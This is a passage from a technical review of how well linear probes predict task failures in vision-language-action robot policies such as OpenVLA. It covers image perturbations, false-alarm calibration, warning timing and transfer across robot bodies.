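Mahato and Ren found that a failure probe that scored well under one change to the camera image scored much worse under another. They ran OpenVLA on five LIBERO tasks and covered part of the image with a black rectangle, which cut the policy's success rate from 57% to 17%. They then fitted a logistic probe to detect when a failure was at most 20 steps away, and scored it with a 15-step window. On failed episodes with the rectangle, the probe reached an AUC of 0.972. When they shifted the image instead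 and kept the probe's weights, its AUC fell to 0.689.

Even the smaller figure may be too high, because fitting and testing used the same tasks, starting states and random seed. A third disturbance, a color shift, caused no failures, so it could not test the probe.

The probe also gave an average of 3.32 separate warnings per episode with undisturbed images. Some may have been justified, since the policy failed in 43 of 100 such episodes, but so many warnings would be impractical for an operator. Mahato and Ren had set the threshold so that the highest 5% of scores on these episodes would count as warnings, and because an episode has hundreds of steps, even that small share can produce several warnings.

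A moved camera is likely to be harder still. *Homeward* (2026) cites a benchmark on which camera shifts lowered VLA performance more than any other disturbance. OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 62.5% of tests with altered cameras and in 22.0% under the largest shifts. One reason, described in *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), is that the same image patch shows a different point in the workspace after the camera moves. Another, according to *VLA Models Are More Generalizable Than You Think* (2025), is that a new viewpoint can substantially shift the outputs of pretrained image encoders.

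Such a shift can make a probe's readings wrong even when the information is still in the activations. If a camera change adds the same vector d to every activation, the reading w · h + b changes by w · d in every frame. Suppose this raises all height readings by 4 cm. The readings still rank the frames in the right order, so a correlation or an AUC would not reveal the problem. But an alarm meant to go off when the gripper drops below 5 cm would not go off until it dropped below 1 cm. Refitting the probe would remove the offset, so a good score after refitting doesn't show that the original probe was still safe to use. The direct test is to move only the camera and compare the already fitted probe's readings with the true positions, but published tests of this kind are hard to find.

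### What a monitor needs

A monitor needs stable readings and a threshold that gives an acceptable number of errors over whole episodes. Suppose a score wrongly exceeds its threshold on 1% of steps. If the steps were independent, the chance of no false alarm in 300 steps would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. Neighboring scores are correlated, so the real chance would be higher, but a threshold chosen from the per-step error rate can still be far too sensitive.

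Conformal calibration sets the threshold from whole episodes instead. With 99 successful episodes, a researcher can take the highest score from each and use the 95th lowest of these as the threshold. A new successful episode then has at most a 5% chance of exceeding it if it comes from the same conditions. This guarantee no longer applies when the task or camera changes. *SAFECAST* (2026) includes deliberately altered episodes in training and calibration to make detectors more robust.

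A low false-alarm rate is also of little use if the warnings come too late. Rogers, Lin and Brown (2026), in *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?*, measured the timing of warnings for OpenVLA on ten LIBERO tasks. They restored saved simulator states from failed episodes and let the policy try again from each one. They defined the point of no return as the moment after which at most about 10% of these attempts succeeded.

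| Alarm threshold | Successful episodes with a false alarm | Failures flagged before the point of no return | Median warning time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 64% | 88% | 190 steps |
| 0.7 | 25% | 55% | 160 steps |
| 0.9 | 14% | 33% | 70 steps |

Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing*, look for a threshold that, with high probability, keeps false alarms below one limit and early detections above another. On familiar tasks, both targets held in every run for which they found such a threshold, compared with 57% to 71% of runs for the baselines. The guarantee carried over only partly to new tasks, where the false-alarm target held in 40% to 86% of runs, compared with at most 21% for the baselines.

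These results hold whether or not the policy uses the signal. A probe that detects a stalled arm in the image can be a good alarm even if no later layer uses that information. To support a claim about how a policy chooses its actions, researchers need interventions, which they have to repeat for each policy. For example, MIND's clamps usually moved OpenVLA's arm as the labels described but π0.5's arm the opposite way. Ahmed and colleagues have not yet tried the clamp on a physical robot, and the real-robot edits by Buurmeijer and colleagues targeted choices of grasp and object rather than logged physical quantities.

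### Other robot bodies

Very few experiments have tested whether a label carries over from one robot body to another. MolmoBot's wrist experiments, the DROID recordings and the real-robot tests of both progress and MIND all use Franka arms, so success across these settings is not evidence about other arms. Some labels could not transfer even in principle, because "joint 7" has no counterpart on a six-joint arm and the aperture of a two-finger gripper doesn't describe a five-finger hand. The position of the end effector in meters seems more likely to transfer.

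*LACE* (2026) provides the closest test of a fixed probe. It fits probes for pose and location on images of people and applies them to images of robots. But it studies a visual encoder trained to align human and robot bodies, not a policy that controls a robot.

*DexLatentWorld* (2026) gives a reason to expect that labels will transfer poorly between robots. It studies a world model, which predicts how a scene will change, for 11 different robot bodies. A linear probe identified the body from the encoder's features with 85.3% accuracy, where chance was 9.1%. Accuracy was only 26.6% from the model's "latent actions", a compressed code for movement designed to work across bodies. If a VLA's activations also differ strongly between bodies, a probe fitted on one robot could easily be wrong on another. One test would be to record two robots reaching for the same measured points, fit the position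 probe on only one, and check its accuracy on the other.
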